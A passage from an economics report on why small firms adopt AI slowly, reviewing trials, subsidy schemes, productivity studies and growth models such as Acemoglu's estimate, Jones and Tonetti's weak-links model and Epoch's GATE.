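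The researchers randomly gave some of the entrepreneurs unlimited access to a WhatsApp assistant that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions, and users could type a number to get more detail on any of them. The control group got business training guides, which earlier research had found to have almost no effect. Both groups got regular reminders to use what they had been given. The researchers then surveyed revenue and profits four times over two months, and 97% of participants answered every round.

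On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on business performance. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.06 standard deviations to a gain of 0.16, so a modest benefit is still possible.

The average combined opposite results for stronger and weaker businesses. Businesses that had been performing below the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those above it may have done over 15% better, according to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance, so the pattern is less likely to be due to chance.

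Weaker and stronger performers asked similar questions, got similar advice and were about equally likely to act on it, but they chose different suggestions. Weaker performers tended to pick generic ones, such as cutting prices and spending more on advertising, which can easily lose money. Stronger performers found changes that suited their own business. One found another source of power during blackouts, and another introduced a car-wash detergent that customers wanted. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of the messages and survey answers, so it is less certain than the difference in the two groups' results.

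The trial removed most of the usual barriers to starting. The assistant was free and ran in an app that nearly 90% of Kenyans use, and the reminders made it hard to forget. But it gave its advice as a list, which left the entrepreneurs to judge for themselves which items fitted their business. It also ran on GPT-4, which is far behind today's models. A newer system that asked about the firm's customers and costs before recommending a price cut might avoid the worst of the harm, but this trial can't show whether it would.

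### Vouchers and training

The UK's Help to Grow: Digital scheme came close to testing what happens when a government cuts the price of software but leaves most other costs in place. The UK government's *Final opportunity for businesses to access Help to Grow* describes a scheme designed for 100,000 small and medium firms. It offered free advice and a voucher for up to half the cost of pre-approved software, capped at £5,000. The scheme wasn't specifically about AI.

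Very few firms used Help to Grow Digital. The scheme attracted 1,507 applications and issued 1,377 vouchers, of which firms redeemed 830, according to Computing's *Why did 'Help to Grow Digital' fail?* That is 0.8% of the firms the scheme was meant to reach. *Help to Grow* (2023), the UK government's official evaluation, counted a voucher as redeemed when a firm began a free trial, so the 830 figure overstates how many firms bought anything.

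The scheme's planned budgets for four years came to £296 million, according to a minister's letter to the UK Parliament. TechRadar's *UK government software subsidy scheme is an unsurprising failure so far* reported that the scheme had spent less than 7% of about £300 million. The 830 vouchers were worth at most £5,000 each, or £4.15 million in total. If the scheme spent close to £20 million, vouchers made up at most about a fifth of that.

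This fits the fixed-cost model, in which halving the price of software persuades few extra firms, but it isn't a clean test. The accountants' body ACCA, in *Read about our recommendations to improve this support initiative for SMEs*, partly blamed the eligibility rules, especially those on employee numbers, and the limited choice of accounting software. Many firms had never heard of the scheme. Applying for a voucher also takes a fixed amount of effort, which hardly seems worthwhile for a few hundred pounds off.

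Training has a mixed record too. The Greater London Authority's "Grow with AI" programme couldn't recruit enough small firms for a reliable estimate of its effects. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's *Lessons from the implementation and evaluation of the Greater London Authority "Grow with AI" programme*, firms in the two treated groups took more steps towards adoption than the control group. But attitudes towards AI worsened in every group, even as firms came to understand its costs and benefits better. Interviewees said the tools were less ready to use than the organisers had expected. Learning more about AI may have shown some of these firms that waiting was sensible.

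Researchers have since designed trials that should separate the obstacles better. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI adoption in SMEs* describes one that compares access to AI tools with help implementing them, which is close to comparing a free subscription with easier setup. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, 300 to 400 small and medium firms would attend half-day workshops in December 2025 before being randomly assigned. All the firms had expressed interest in AI, so we won't learn much from the results about owners who see no use for it. *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* (2025), also in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a trial of a structured training programme called AI Klub.

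The firms that most need studying are the hardest to recruit. *Why Don't Small Firms Adopt Analytics?*, a trial proposal in the AEA RCT Registry, notes that almost all the evidence from rich countries is observational. Such evidence can show which firms adopt but not which obstacle is decisive, because adopters differ from other firms in ways that researchers can't see. The proposal reports no known randomised trial on ordinary owner-run shops with physical premises, and plans one with 200 to 250 independent retailers in the rural US.

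### Good management and good use of AI

In its research on management practices and technology, the ONS found that well-managed British firms are more likely to adopt AI. It concluded that organisational ability helps firms overcome barriers such as lack of expertise. The finding is a correlation, and good managers may adopt more because they also run larger, more profitable firms with more to gain.

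A direct effect is plausible. In DSIT's interviews, mid-sized and large firms often formally estimated the return before buying AI, while micro and small firms usually relied on trial and error. One micro business called its approach "completely ad-hoc and arbitrary" and put this down to being small. Trial and error works well for a $20 subscription but less well for deciding whether to rebuild the ordering system.

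The Kenyan results also suggest that good judgement increases the benefit from AI. However, past profits are only a rough measure of management, since a good location or loyal customers also raise them.

Managers matter most when AI changes how the firm works. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied AI in US manufacturing with Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021, before the spread of chatbots. They found that firms lost productivity and profit in the short run as they adjusted production, and gained only later. The losses fell mainly on older businesses and were smaller where managers pursued growth. A small firm with little cash may not be able to absorb the losses, even if the investment would eventually pay off. Factory owners faced the same problem when they had to rebuild around electric motors.

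Management may matter much less for tools that workers choose themselves. In *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use*, Calefato, Pajonk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 154 software developers at small and medium Italian firms. Developers who found the tools productive, enjoyable and easy to use were more likely to intend to keep using them. Colleagues' expectations and the firm's support made no significant difference. The study measured intentions rather than actual use, and developers can judge code more easily than most workers can judge legal or financial advice.

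### Does low use mean the tools aren't good enough?

Firms may use AI lightly because good tools are hard to adopt, or because the tools can't yet do enough of the work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for the second explanation in early 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an episode with the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

Patel called diffusion "cope", meaning an excuse people make when a model can't do something. He argued that if AI could do the same jobs as people, firms would find it easier to take on. A new employee is slow to learn the business and may turn out to be a bad choice, while an AI system can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and a firm that has vetted one copy can take on as many as it likes. Employers already put up with the hassle of hiring people, and pay them more than $50 trillion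 a year.

In his own small business, he has spent years building AI tools for tasks such as picking the best clips from a transcript, which should suit a language model perfectly. The models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job. He still hires people because a human editor learns his tastes over several months, and he has found no comparable way to help a model improve.

Amodei replied that diffusion delays are real, even though AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies. A developer can start using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, almost immediately. At a large enterprise, the tool first has to pass legal, security and compliance checks. Executives far from AI research have to understand why it might be worth spending $50 million, and then explain to the managers below them how 3,000 developers will start using it. Amodei has a commercial interest in blaming procurement,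 but these steps are ordinary in a large company. He also agreed that current systems fall well short of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center".

They disagreed more sharply about learning on the job. Amodei said that few users of coding tools complain that the model doesn't know their company, because it can read the existing code. Patel answered that programming is unusual because so much of what a worker needs to know is written down. His point applies especially to small firms. In a five-person business, the owner often remembers which customers pay late and which supplier to call in an emergency, and there may be no written record for an AI system to read.

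The fixed-cost model is consistent with both views. Suppose an AI system could do all the work of a $50,000-a-year job for $10,000 a year. A firm that spent $15,000 to start using it would recover that money in four and a half months, and most owners would find the time. So Patel is right that slow adoption is evidence that AI can't yet replace whole employees at most firms. But a tool that saves each worker an hour or two a month can be useful and still not repay a small firm's starting costs, so Amodei is also right that friction can slow the adoption of useful AI. Today's lag is therefore a poor guide to how quickly small firms would adopt much more capable AI.

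Hiring isn't a perfect comparison for small firms either. Most small businesses in the US have no employees. Many have too little work for a second person, but some owners probably turn work away because hiring is a hassle. Those owners might put off adopting a capable AI system for the same reason.

Amodei describes large enterprises as slow adopters and start-ups as fast ones, while most surveys find more AI use at large firms. Part of the difference is that Amodei was describing how long a company takes to roll out a particular product, whereas a large company counts as a user in a survey as soon as one department uses any AI.

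Start-ups are also unusual small firms. They often employ software developers and have few old systems to replace, advantages that a 20-year-old building firm of the same size lacks. New firms are increasingly likely to have AI from the start. A small firm can be slow to adopt AI even without a legal department. Among British firms of all sizes that had adopted AI, 71% told DSIT they had considered it for about a year first, although one year was the shortest answer recorded, so some probably took less time.

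### Which obstacles better AI could remove

More capable AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, could do much of the work of getting started. An agent with access to a firm's email and accounts could notice that the owner retypes every invoice and offer to automate the task. It could then write software to connect the two systems and show the owner how to use it. One mid-sized British construction firm told DSIT that it had too many systems that didn't link together for AI to get a true picture of the business. An agent could tackle that too, if it could work reliably with old and messy records.

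The owner's attention is harder to replace. Someone has to grant the agent access, explain how the business works and decide which of its suggestions to accept, and in a small firm that is usually the owner. Amodei gave the example of old software that someone has to rewrite before a new tool will work: "Yes, the model can do that, but I have to tell the model". In the example at the start of this section, suppose agents did everything except 60 hours of work that only the owner could do. At $50 an hour, starting would still cost $3,000. Firms with 4 to 19 workers, which didn't adopt when starting cost $15,000, would now do so, but firms with fewer than four workers, including the many with no employees, still wouldn't because they couldn't recover the $3,000 within a year.

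Checking will take less time as AI makes fewer mistakes, but someone will still be liable for those that remain. In DSIT's survey, 84% of firms using AI said people gave at least some input or checked its output. An architecture practice asked who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building design. Insurers, courts and professional bodies have to decide that, however good the model is, and a small practice can't easily absorb the loss if they hold it liable.

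Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026), in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, found the same concern in 2023 interviews with 27 workers at 21 small and medium businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. Most of the workers' effort went into turning AI drafts into something they could defend to a client, by checking them against professional standards, tracing sources and correcting whatever didn't fit local institutions or language. Some of the errors came from the models' poor knowledge of African places and languages, and better models should make fewer of them. But the workers also kept some decisions for themselves because their reputations were at stake.

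Customers may not want AI even when it works. "My business is personal. People want a human," one owner said in the Federal Reserve's survey. Some owners are surely projecting their own tastes onto customers, and few customers care who does the bookkeeping. But a more capable agent doesn't provide the human company or attention that some customers are partly paying for.

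## Measured effects of AI use on productivity and jobs

Employment at firms that use AI has changed little so far. Estimates of these firms' productivity gains range from almost nothing to about 4%. The best evidence comes from studies that link adoption to official or company records. Randomised trials would be better, but the few on small businesses covered unusual groups, such as young Kenyan entrepreneurs and high-growth start-ups, and had mixed results.

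### Pay, hours and output at firms that adopted

Denmark has the most detailed records. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of each person's monthly pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should have an early effect, including accountants, office clerks and software developers.

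Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot use had no effect on workers' pay or hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used chatbots nor been encouraged to, and users without encouragement earned about 4% more. But both groups had already earned that much more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. To remove this difference, Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay changed in each group after that date, a method called difference-in-differences.

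The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported saving more than an hour a day. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use also didn't change relative to other workplaces.

Early-career jobs did become scarcer in several of these occupations in Denmark, as they have in the US, but the fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The researchers estimate that adoption could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of the roughly 0.6-point fall in the early-career share of jobs. In contrast, American research links AI adoption to less junior hiring. *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), puts the drop at US companies adopting AI at 13%. But much of the American work infers AI use from job adverts or from which occupations AI could affect, whereas the Danish researchers asked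 workers what they and their employers did.

The Danish study can't show whether output rose, because its data from company accounts end in 2022. Most users (85%) put the time they saved into other tasks, so a workplace could have produced more with the same staff on the same pay. The study's data on pay and hours end in December 2024, so they also can't show the effects of the much more capable models released since then.

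The best evidence on output comes from *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper covering more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and US. It estimates that AI adoption raises output per worker by 4% in the short run, with no loss of jobs.

Well-run firms may both adopt AI and do well for other reasons. To reduce this bias, the researchers matched each EU firm with similar American firms and used the American adoption rate to predict the EU firm's, instead of relying on the EU firm's own decision. A good manager in Germany can't affect how many American firms adopt AI, so this removes much of the bias, but not all of it. If an industry is booming in both the US and Europe, its American firms may adopt AI early while its European firms become more productive for reasons unrelated to AI.

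The paper attributes the 4% gain to capital deepening, which means that adopters had more equipment, software and other capital per worker. Firms had to pay for that capital, so the gain was not free. The data span five years, according to heise online's *Economically significant*, so some must predate ChatGPT and describe older kinds of AI.

Workers at the adopting European firms also earned more, which doesn't fit the Danish result well. The results may differ because the European study covers AI that firms bought and built into their operations, while many Danish workers had only used a chatbot.

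*Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity* matched Irish firms that adopted AI with similar firms that didn't, using data for 2013 to 2024. It found that the average productivity gains were small, delayed and short-lived, though some groups of firms did better. A European Central Bank analysis compared employment trends at firms that used AI and firms that didn't, and concluded that AI isn't yet replacing jobs, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026).

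These estimates are much smaller than the gains found in experiments on particular tasks. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report productivity gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. Both sets of results can be correct if AI helps with only a small part of the working week. Suppose workers get 25% more done per hour on tasks that take up a tenth of their time. They can then finish those tasks in 20% less time, which saves 2% of their total hours. The firm gains the full 2% only if workers use the saved time well. In addition, more than 70% of the experiments tested simple, well-defined tasks, which make up only part of most jobs.

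### What owners and executives report

A four-country survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues found that AI was widely used but had very little effect. Over 90% of executives reported no effect on employment over the past three years, and 89% reported none on labour productivity, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). AI raised productivity by an estimated 0.29% on average. If that average covers all firms, the 11% that reported an effect had an average net gain of about 2.6%. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026) and also found gains, which varied by sector.

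Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said in June 2026 that 71% of small employers using AI had reported higher productivity, according to Princeton Info.

The 71% who reported a gain were all AI users, while the executive survey, in which only 11% noticed any effect, also included firms that don't use AI. This explains only a little of the gap, because nearly 70% of the firms in the executive survey did use AI. A better explanation is that a small gain is easier to notice in a small firm. If the owner of a five-person business saves two hours a week, that is 1% of the firm's 200 weekly hours, and the owner can truthfully report that productivity has risen. A finance director at a company of 500, where a few people save two hours each, would reasonably report no effect.

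Surveys of current users also leave out firms that tried AI and gave up. Suppose 100 firms try it and 40 stop because it didn't help. If 71% of the remaining 60 report a gain, that is only about 43 of the original 100.

Users may also overestimate the gain, for example by remembering a letter that took two minutes to draft and forgetting the half-hour they spent correcting another. Humlum and Vestergaard consider it possible that workers overestimate the benefits, but they doubt this explains everything, because 97.7% of chatbot users correctly reported that AI had not changed their pay.

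Reports about jobs are probably more reliable, since an owner knows how many people are on the payroll. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of US firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks, and that 2% of firms had reduced employment because of AI. In the British Chambers of Commerce survey that the Institute for Social and Economic Research helped analyse, 95% of small and medium firms using AI said it had not affected the size of their workforce over the past year.

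These answers can still miss lost work. An owner who decides not to replace a departing worker may not think of this as a job cut. A small firm may also use AI instead of paying a freelance copywriter, who was never on its payroll. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for skills such as writing and translation has fallen by 20% to 50% in online labour markets. Many of those freelancers are themselves small businesses without employees, so some small firms may be saving money at the expense of others.

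### The productivity J-curve

The J-curve, in which results get worse before they improve, comes partly from how productivity is measured. While staff organize records, test tools and work out new procedures, their hours count as an input, but the procedures they create don't count as output, so measured productivity falls. Later, the firm benefits from the procedures without creating them again, and measured productivity rises above its old level. The economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described this pattern in a 2021 paper, *The Productivity J-Curve*.

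A hypothetical firm has 10 workers, who together work 16,000 hours a year and produce $100 of output an hour. It spends 800 of those hours reorganising around AI in the first year and 320 in the second. If the project works, each hour of ordinary work produces 3% more than at the start in the second year and 8% more in the third. If it fails, ordinary work is no more productive than before.

| Year | Hours spent reorganising | Measured output per hour, project works | Measured output per hour, project fails |
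| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | 800 | $95 | $95 |
| 2 | 320 | $101 | $98 |
| 3 | 0 | $108 | $100 |

Nobody can tell from first-year productivity figures which firm has the successful project. Valuing the 800 hours at cost and adding them to output wouldn't help, because the failed project cost just as much. A disappointing year is therefore consistent with the J-curve but isn't evidence for it.

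Researchers could tell the two cases apart if firms recorded the time they spent on reorganising. They could then calculate output per hour of ordinary work, which in the second year would be $103 in the successful firm and $100 in the other. They could also follow the same firms for several years, including any that close, and check whether productivity rises with time since adoption. For listed companies, a rising share price may show that investors think the spending has created something valuable. Small firms have no share price, and few record how staff spend their time, so a J-curve would be especially hard to detect among them.

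In the Danish survey, about 26% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved fitting AI into the workplace, which could raise productivity later. Another 35% involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Much of that work will continue for as long as AI output needs checking.

The J-curve probably doesn't explain why a typical small firm gains little from AI. The curve requires a costly reorganisation, like those behind the early losses at US manufacturers. A business that pays $30 a month for a chatbot to draft emails has hardly reorganised anything, so it has no early losses to recover from. If it gains little now, it will probably keep gaining little until it uses AI for more of its work or the tools improve.

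### National productivity figures

US productivity grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026. Output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% and was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026).

US productivity growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter. The annual rate was 0.3% in the first quarter, which Quartz (2026) reported as a revision from 0.8%, and 2.1% in the second. The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.6%, with manufacturing at only 0.3%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

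Productivity growth over a full year is steadier, but the latest figure is only 0.2 points above the 2.2% yearly average for the current business cycle, which began in late 2019. Revisions can be as large as that gap. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised the cycle average from 2.0% to 2.2%, mainly because it found that people had worked fewer hours than it previously estimated. The bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the latest yearly figure as 2.1% before the recent revision.

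An AI effect of a plausible size could easily go undetected in these figures. About 32% of US employment was at firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26. If all of those firms had gained the 4% estimated for Europe, national productivity would be about 1.3% higher, or a little over 0.4 points a year if spread over three years. If the executives' average of 0.29% is closer to the truth, the effect is about 0.1 points a year, which is too small to detect.

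Even a clear acceleration in productivity wouldn't show that AI caused it. The economists in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) attributed this year's growth to strong spending, weak hiring and a slow-growing labour force, without mentioning AI. But AI could be contributing to the weak hiring, because firms that get more done with it may need fewer new staff. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would have to check whether productivity rose most in the industries and firms that use AI most, after allowing for how fast they were already growing.

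British figures have a worse version of the same problem. *Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026) reports that output per hour rose 2.5% in the year to the third quarter, and notes a suggestion in the Financial Times that AI adoption may have contributed to the strong quarter. However, output per hour has grown 8.8% since 2019 by the official statisticians' new method and 3.4% by the old one. The two methods use the same output figures and differ only in how they count hours. The 5.4-point difference is larger than the whole gain that the European study attributes to adopting AI.

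### Do small firms and heavy users gain differently?

The European study found that medium and large firms got most of the gains, and that investment in software, data and training helps firms benefit from AI. Together, these findings fit the fixed-cost model. Small firms may also gain, but their sales swing more from year to year, which makes a gain of a few percent hard to detect.

The payroll company Gusto found that small businesses using AI became more productive and hired more people, though the gains were smaller than AI vendors had promised (Crumley, 2026, *This Study Says AI Isn’t Killing Jobs*). Gusto's finding is weaker evidence than the European study because owners of growing businesses are more likely to try new tools.

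Judging by the gains measured so far, slow adoption by small firms reduces US output only slightly. Roughly three-quarters of firms with fewer than 50 employees don't use AI, and small firms produce perhaps 18% to 25% of output. If all the non-users adopted AI and gained the full 4%, total output would rise by between 0.5% and 0.8%. This estimate is generous for today's AI, because the measured gains went mostly to larger firms, but it would be far too low for AI that could do most office work.

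Estimates of whether heavier AI users gain more depend a great deal on how researchers account for selection. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked AI spending on Ramp to workforce records for 21,559 US firms. The firms that spent most on AI increased employment by about 10% after adopting it, and entry-level employment by 12%. Light spenders, the group that most resembles ordinary small businesses, had no statistically significant change.

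A correlation between AI spending and firm growth doesn't establish that the spending caused the growth. A start-up that has just raised money is likely to hire people and buy a lot of AI in the same year, and venture-backed firms are among the heaviest AI spenders on Ramp. Comparing each firm with its own past doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of funding, because both arrive at about the same time. In Denmark, even the heaviest AI users had no gain in pay after researchers adjusted for selection.

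Using official US data, Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more functions and tasks, and investing more in it, tended to do better commercially. Firms that used AI in more business functions or invested more in it were also more likely to report that it had reduced employment. After accounting for these two factors, the researchers found no significant link between how much workers used AI in their own tasks and job cuts. In Britain, one in ten small and medium firms had AI built for their own needs, and these firms were more likely than users of generic tools to expect to cut staff.

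These are correlations too, and strong firms can afford more AI. Still, they suggest that a firm is more likely to cut jobs when it builds AI into its operations than when its staff use chatbots to help with their existing work. Few small firms have built AI into their operations, so their experience to date is little guide to how doing so would affect their employment.

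## Growth models: how far slow firms hold back the whole economy

If small firms start using very powerful AI five years after larger ones, the whole economy probably ends up one to three years behind where it would otherwise have been. This estimate comes from a simple calculation set out below and depends mainly on how easily the fast firms' output can replace the slow firms' output. The main growth models of AI treat all firms as one, although one model indirectly allows for slow adoption.

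### When fast firms' output replaces slow firms' output

Suppose large firms produce 56.5% of output and double their productivity, while small firms produce the other 43.5% and their productivity stays the same. If buyers don't care which firms they buy from, total output rises by 56.5%. If every product needs a fixed amount from each group, total output doesn't rise, because the large firms' extra output can't be used without more output from small firms.

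Most cases lie in between. Economists describe them with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2 means that if small firms' prices rise by 1% relative to large firms' prices, the quantity people buy from small firms falls by about 2% relative to the quantity they buy from large ones. The standard formula is

Y = [a × L^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − a) × S^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where Y is total output, L and S are the outputs of large and small firms, a is large firms' initial share of output and σ is the elasticity. Y, L and S all start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula shortens to Y = 1/(a/L + (1 − a)/S), so doubling L gives 1/(0.565/2 + 0.435), or 1.39.

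| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in output if workers and equipment stay put | Rise in output if they move freely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 0% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 44% |
| 1 | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 52% | 56.5% |
| Perfect substitutes | 56.5% | 100% |

The right-hand column assumes that both groups of firms start out equally productive and that workers can move between them at no cost. Moving helps at both ends of the table. With fixed proportions, large firms need fewer workers, and the rest move to small firms, which removes part of the bottleneck. With perfect substitutes, all the workers move to the large firms and the small ones disappear.

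Slow firms cap total output only when the elasticity is below 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 and workers unable to change firms, even unlimited gains at large firms raise total output to only about 2.3 times its starting level (1/0.435). If workers can move, the cap rises to about 5.3 times, because small firms can hire the workers large firms no longer need.

The weights are only illustrative. The 43.5% is the official output share of US businesses with fewer than 500 employees, and some of them already use AI heavily. If slow firms produce 20% of output, which is closer to the share of firms with fewer than 50 employees, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, then doubling output in the rest of the economy raises total output by 67%. However much the rest of the economy grows, total output can't exceed five times its starting level.

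The elasticity of substitution between small and large firms varies so much between markets that nobody has a single figure for it. Shoppers can easily switch from an independent bakery to a supermarket, so the elasticity there is well above 1. But the supermarket still needs electricians however efficient its tills become, and if most electricians work for small firms, the elasticity is low.

The elasticity hardly matters when the productivity gain is small. If large firms become 4% more productive, roughly the gain that the European study of AI adoption found, total output rises by 2.2% or 2.3% at any elasticity of 0.3 or higher. In that case, slow firms hold back the economy roughly in proportion to their size. They become a serious bottleneck only when AI makes other firms much more productive.

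### What a five-year lag does

A firm that adopts late holds back the economy much less than one that never adopts. Suppose large firms' productivity grows by 2% a year until very capable AI arrives and by 20% a year after that, and small firms' growth speeds up in the same way five years later. The table shows how far the economy ends up behind one in which small firms keep pace, if workers and equipment don't move between firms.

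| Elasticity of substitution | Slow firms produce 20% | Slow firms produce 43.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect substitutes | 0.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 0.5 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 0.3 | 1.8 years | 2.9 years |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |

Once the small firms speed up too, all firms grow at 20% and the economy stays the same distance behind where it would have been without the lag. A fixed lag therefore lowers the level of output but doesn't permanently lower its growth rate, and the delay can't be longer than the lag. If slow firms produce 20% of output and the elasticity is 0.5, doubling the lag to ten years makes the delay 3.3 years.

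In that case, an economic takeoff would also show up in the statistics before small firms adopted AI. With the five-year lag, growth jumps from 2% to about 16% in the first year, slips to 13.5% by the fifth as the slow firms become a tighter bottleneck, and then reaches 20%. Only when the elasticity is close to zero does the takeoff stay hidden until the slow firms adopt.

These figures assume that small firms eventually get the same benefit as large ones. If small firms' productivity instead kept growing at 2% forever, and nobody could replace what they produce, growth in the whole economy would eventually fall back towards 2%.

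### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to have a small effect over ten years, for reasons that have little to do with slow firms. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that when some tasks become cheaper, the economy gains roughly in proportion to how much it spends on them:

gain in productivity ≈ share of GDP from affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

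Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains that he bases the share of the economy affected on two other papers. One estimates that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and he uses the other to conclude that AI would be worth using for 23% of those tasks, or 4.6% of the economy. He then multiplies this share by an average cost saving of about 14% to get the TFP gain.

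The model accounts for adoption only through the 23%. In the estimate, by the end of the ten years, firms have adopted AI everywhere it is profitable and nowhere else. There is no adoption curve and no distinction between small and large firms. Because the formula is proportional, the gain would fall by a fifth, from 0.66% to about 0.53%, if firms producing a fifth of output adopted nothing and their tasks were typical.

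Estimates of how many tasks AI affects, and how much it saves on them, matter far more than that. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and got a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with less than 0.1 for Acemoglu. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework but counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. It bases the savings partly on results at businesses that have already adopted generative AI. This could overstate the savings for other firms, since those with the most to gain probably adopted first.

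*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out its most important channels. His summary does state the condition that AI works by making existing tasks cheaper or more productive. That condition fits most of what small firms do with chatbots today, but not AI that speeds up science, and a formula designed for small changes is of little use for analyzing a takeoff.

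### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models much larger changes. It treats production as a long list of essential tasks, each of which can be done by people or machines. A firm switches a task to machines as soon as they are cheaper. The tasks combine through the same kind of formula as the large and small firms above, with an elasticity of 0.3. Tasks that machines still can't do well are "weak links" that limit output however good machines become at everything else.

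Jones and Tonetti apply the ceiling calculation to whole categories of work. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. If AI did all software work with unlimited productivity, GDP would rise by only 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less with 0.3. If AI did the same for all the work that people could do remotely at a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, GDP would rise by less than a fifth.

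These two calculations leave the displaced workers idle, which makes the gains look smaller than they would be. Jones and Tonetti's full model lets people move to the tasks that machines can't do. It also lets automation speed up the production of new ideas, which in turn makes more automation possible. They run it at two speeds:

| | Based on US private business since 1950 | Based on the computer industry since 1987 |
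| --- | --- | --- |
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year, at first | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 9.6% by 2040 |

In the slower version, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. In the faster one, growth accelerates until modeled incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve.

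The model has a single representative firm, so no firm can lag behind another, but its results still reflect slow adoption. Jones and Tonetti measured automation by using ChatGPT's research tool to estimate when machines actually took over each task in each industry. Those dates already reflect the years that firms put off buying machines. The slower version therefore assumes, in effect, that firms will adopt AI about as slowly as they adopted earlier machines. Adding another delay for small firms would count part of that delay twice.

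The low elasticity is harder to apply to firms than to tasks. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 partly because most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below 1, and in their model those estimates are an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. They also point out that computers' share of US income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew rapidly. A share can fall like this when something becomes abundant and its complements don't. But this evidence is about kinds of work, such as stocktaking and advertising, which a shop can't substitute for each other. Firms are easier to substitute because customers can go to another shop.

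Critics mostly think automation happens too slowly in the model. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives Jones's fastest scenario as 13% growth by 2040, a figure that probably comes from a later version of the work. It forecasts at least 30% by then because automation will come earlier. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) notes that the model has no AI that improves itself and no stock of digital workers that investors can expand directly. New ideas in the model also improve every task in a fixed pattern, whereas in practice investors would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks.

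Coey's point about bottlenecks applies to slow firms too. If thousands of small building firms became the main thing slowing construction, a software company that could speed them up would earn a lot of money. But it would still need the owners' attention, which is often in short supply.

### GATE, where adoption takes no time

The research organisation Epoch AI built a model with nearly the opposite assumptions. The model, described in the technical paper *GATE* (2025), starts with computing power. Investment buys more chips and better algorithms, and AI trained with more computing power can do a larger share of tasks. The computing power left over from training is used to run "digital workers", which do those tasks alongside people. Part of the extra output then pays for more chips.

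GATE has no adoption friction, though it includes several other frictions. A single imaginary planner runs the whole economy and uses AI for a task whenever AI can do it and the benefit exceeds the cost. No firm has to hear about the tool, trust it or find time to set it up. The main friction is on investment. Adding an amount I to a capital stock K costs I + aI²/2K, where a sets how steeply costs rise. The extra cost per unit of added capital is therefore ten times as high when the economy doubles its capital stock as when it adds a tenth. A similar penalty applies to adding computing power.

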